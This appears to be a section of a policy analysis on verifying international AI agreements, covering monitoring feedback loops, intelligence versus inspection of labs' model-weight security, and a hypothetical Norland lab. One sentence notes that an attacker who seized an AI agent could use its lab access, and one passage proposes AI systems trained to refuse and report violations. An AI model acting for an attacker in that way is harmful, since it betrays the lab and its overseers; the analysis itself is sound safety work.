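### How caution can create suspicion

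Daley doubts that it would be satisfied for long. In the feedback loop Daley describes, a host state restricts access because it fears the other side will learn too much from monitoring. The restrictions leave doubt about whether the host is complying. Politicians and officials in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which strengthens the host's fear. Better software can make matters worse, because it may find secrets in data the host has already handed over.

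Daley's argument concerns an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Suppose instead that Norland promises to limit access to Halden's weights and tells the verifier every month how many people can copy them. The verifier compares the figures with Halden's job adverts and works out when a new model is nearly ready. Norland discovers this and switches to an annual figure. Legislators in the verifier's country object that an annual figure could hide eleven months of carelessness and demand visits, which leads Norland to conclude that the verifier wanted access to the lab all along.

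To slow the loop, Daley proposes "filterability". Monitors would collect only what they need to judge compliance, and the host could check what they had gathered, kept and passed on. In the case Daley considers, a monitor might confirm the size of a training run without revealing how the lab trained its model. Filtering is harder for security because, even if inspectors reported only "pass" or "fail", thieves could learn from a "fail" which lab to attack. Inspectors could tell the lab first and report to the verifier only the faults that remained after, say, 30 days. This would make the lab safer, though the verifier would learn less about its past security.

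Daley acknowledges that no filter can control what an intelligence agency infers by combining the inspectors' reports with its own sources. The argument for the loop comes from arms control history, and nobody has measured how strong the loop would be for AI. It can also run in reverse, as when the United States dropped its demand for unlimited missile inspections because it would have had to accept them too. The United States and China both have AI labs to protect, so each has a similar reason to ask for less inspection.

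### Countries that depend on someone else's spies

Most governments could not check a Chinese or American lab for themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that if both countries joined an agreement, a third state might trust them to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating.

This is fairly convincing for secret training runs, because an undeclared Chinese project could threaten the United States directly. It is less convincing for security. Washington might want a Chinese lab to stay easy to enter, for the same reasons that any verifier with a source inside a lab is reluctant to speak, and Beijing might feel the same about American labs. Both could therefore stay silent about weaknesses that a criminal might use against a third country, so their silence would give that country little assurance that the labs are secure.

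Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If a small country reported a weakness in a Chinese lab, Beijing would see the report and could start looking for the source. The draft requires the body to protect whistleblowers' names, but the details of a report can identify a person almost as well as a name. A government that feared exposing its source would probably keep its best evidence to itself.

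Weaker states are unlikely to get an international agency with its own spies. Baker and colleagues point out that such an agency would expose every member to a new source of espionage, while national governments already spy. Even the IAEA has no spies of its own. An inspectorate that could visit labs on its own initiative would help weaker states more, because it could act when neither big power wanted to make an accusation.

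### Fewer people to ask

Intelligence from human sources may also become less useful as AI does more of the labs' work. For now, many people may know something about a leading model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the technical report for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, though the lists are not strictly comparable.

If all 287 GPT-4 contributors knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would talk would be about 94 per cent. With 30 people, it would be 26 per cent. The real chances are not independent, because a frightening security service can silence everyone at once. A state with something to hide would also choose a small, loyal group, and automation would make such a group easier to assemble.

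Baker and colleagues expect labs to still keep human leaders, people who oversee AI systems, and workers who build and maintain data centres. A maintenance worker might know that a door doesn't lock but would seldom know who can copy the weights. The few people who did know would be easier for the lab to watch, and easier to identify if one of them talked.

When fewer people have access, a thief also has fewer employees to bribe. As with other kinds of hardening, this makes the lab more secure but makes it harder for the verifier to confirm that security. AI agents would create new weaknesses, because an attacker who took control of one could use whatever access the lab had given it.

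Baker and colleagues mention AI informants as a possible replacement for human sources. An agreement could require labs to train the AI systems that do their engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove this training, but they would then know about the violation and might disclose it. A verifier would also need some assurance that the reports came from the lab's AI and not from an official in the host state. For now, AI informants are much less proven than human ones.

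### Three ways to check one rule

Suppose the verifier and Norland agree on a three-part rule. Labs must keep the unpublished weights of their best models at declared sites. They must limit the ability to copy those weights to 40 people at each site. Each government must report a theft within ten days of learning about it. The two sides could check compliance with intelligence alone, with routine inspections of declared sites, or with intelligence that triggers a limited inspection.

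| What goes wrong | Intelligence alone | Inspection alone | Intelligence that triggers inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forgotten copy sits at an undeclared site | An insider might mention it | Inspectors never go there | Inspectors can find it if a tip names the place |
| 200 people can copy the weights | The verifier needs a source inside | Access records would probably show it | Inspectors find it only if the site attracts suspicion |
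| The lab conceals a theft | Stolen files might turn up abroad | Altered records could fool the inspectors | Inspectors know which records to examine |
| Nobody at the lab has noticed a theft | The verifier has to be watching the right thief | Inspectors would almost certainly miss it | A tip might lead to the route the thief used |
| Norland's government has taken a copy | An intercepted order might reveal it | Inspectors can't search government computers | Inspectors still can't search them |

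Intelligence and inspection largely miss different things, which is the best argument for combining them. Suppose 20 of 100 sites break the rule, and in a year intelligence raises suspicion about 30 per cent of those 20 and 5 per cent of the other 80. That gives ten suspected sites, six that break the rule and four that don't. The verifier can't tell them apart with intelligence alone, and if it accuses all ten, four accusations will be false.

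If inspectors visit the ten suspected sites and recognise a violation 80 per cent of the time, they will confirm about five violations and have a chance to clear the four innocent sites. Visits to ten sites chosen at random would find fewer than two violations. But random visits can catch a careless lab that no spy has noticed, and they don't require anyone to make an accusation.

The verifier could request ten visits based on intelligence and ten chosen at random, which would just fit the limit of 20 a year that Scher and colleagues propose. Norland would not know which ten requests came from spies, so each visit would reveal less about the verifier's sources. The random visits would add about one more confirmed violation. For this to work, Norland must not be able to veto individual visits, and inspectors must look for the same things everywhere. If they went straight to one backup server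 at Halden, they would still expose the engineer who had mentioned it.

Limited access would also make the arrangement easier for Norland to accept. Inspectors could count the accounts with permission to copy the weights, examine the outgoing connection and read the theft reports, without opening the weights or seeing how Halden trains its models. They would still learn something useful to a thief, and a lab that feared Norland's rivals might prefer to show the inspectors nothing.

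Intelligence alone could support a narrower agreement about the buildings that hold the most sensitive models, perhaps with a promise to report thefts. An agreement that includes the limit of 40 people would need inspectors, because a well-run lab would keep the evidence from any spy.

Even with both, about 14 of the 20 rule-breaking sites would go undetected in the first year. If each year's search were independent, a violation that lasted five years would have roughly an 83 per cent chance of being detected. That estimate is optimistic, since the same blind spots tend to persist. Repeated searching also helps only with lasting faults, such as careless access rules. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, and a discovery after five years would come too late to protect them.
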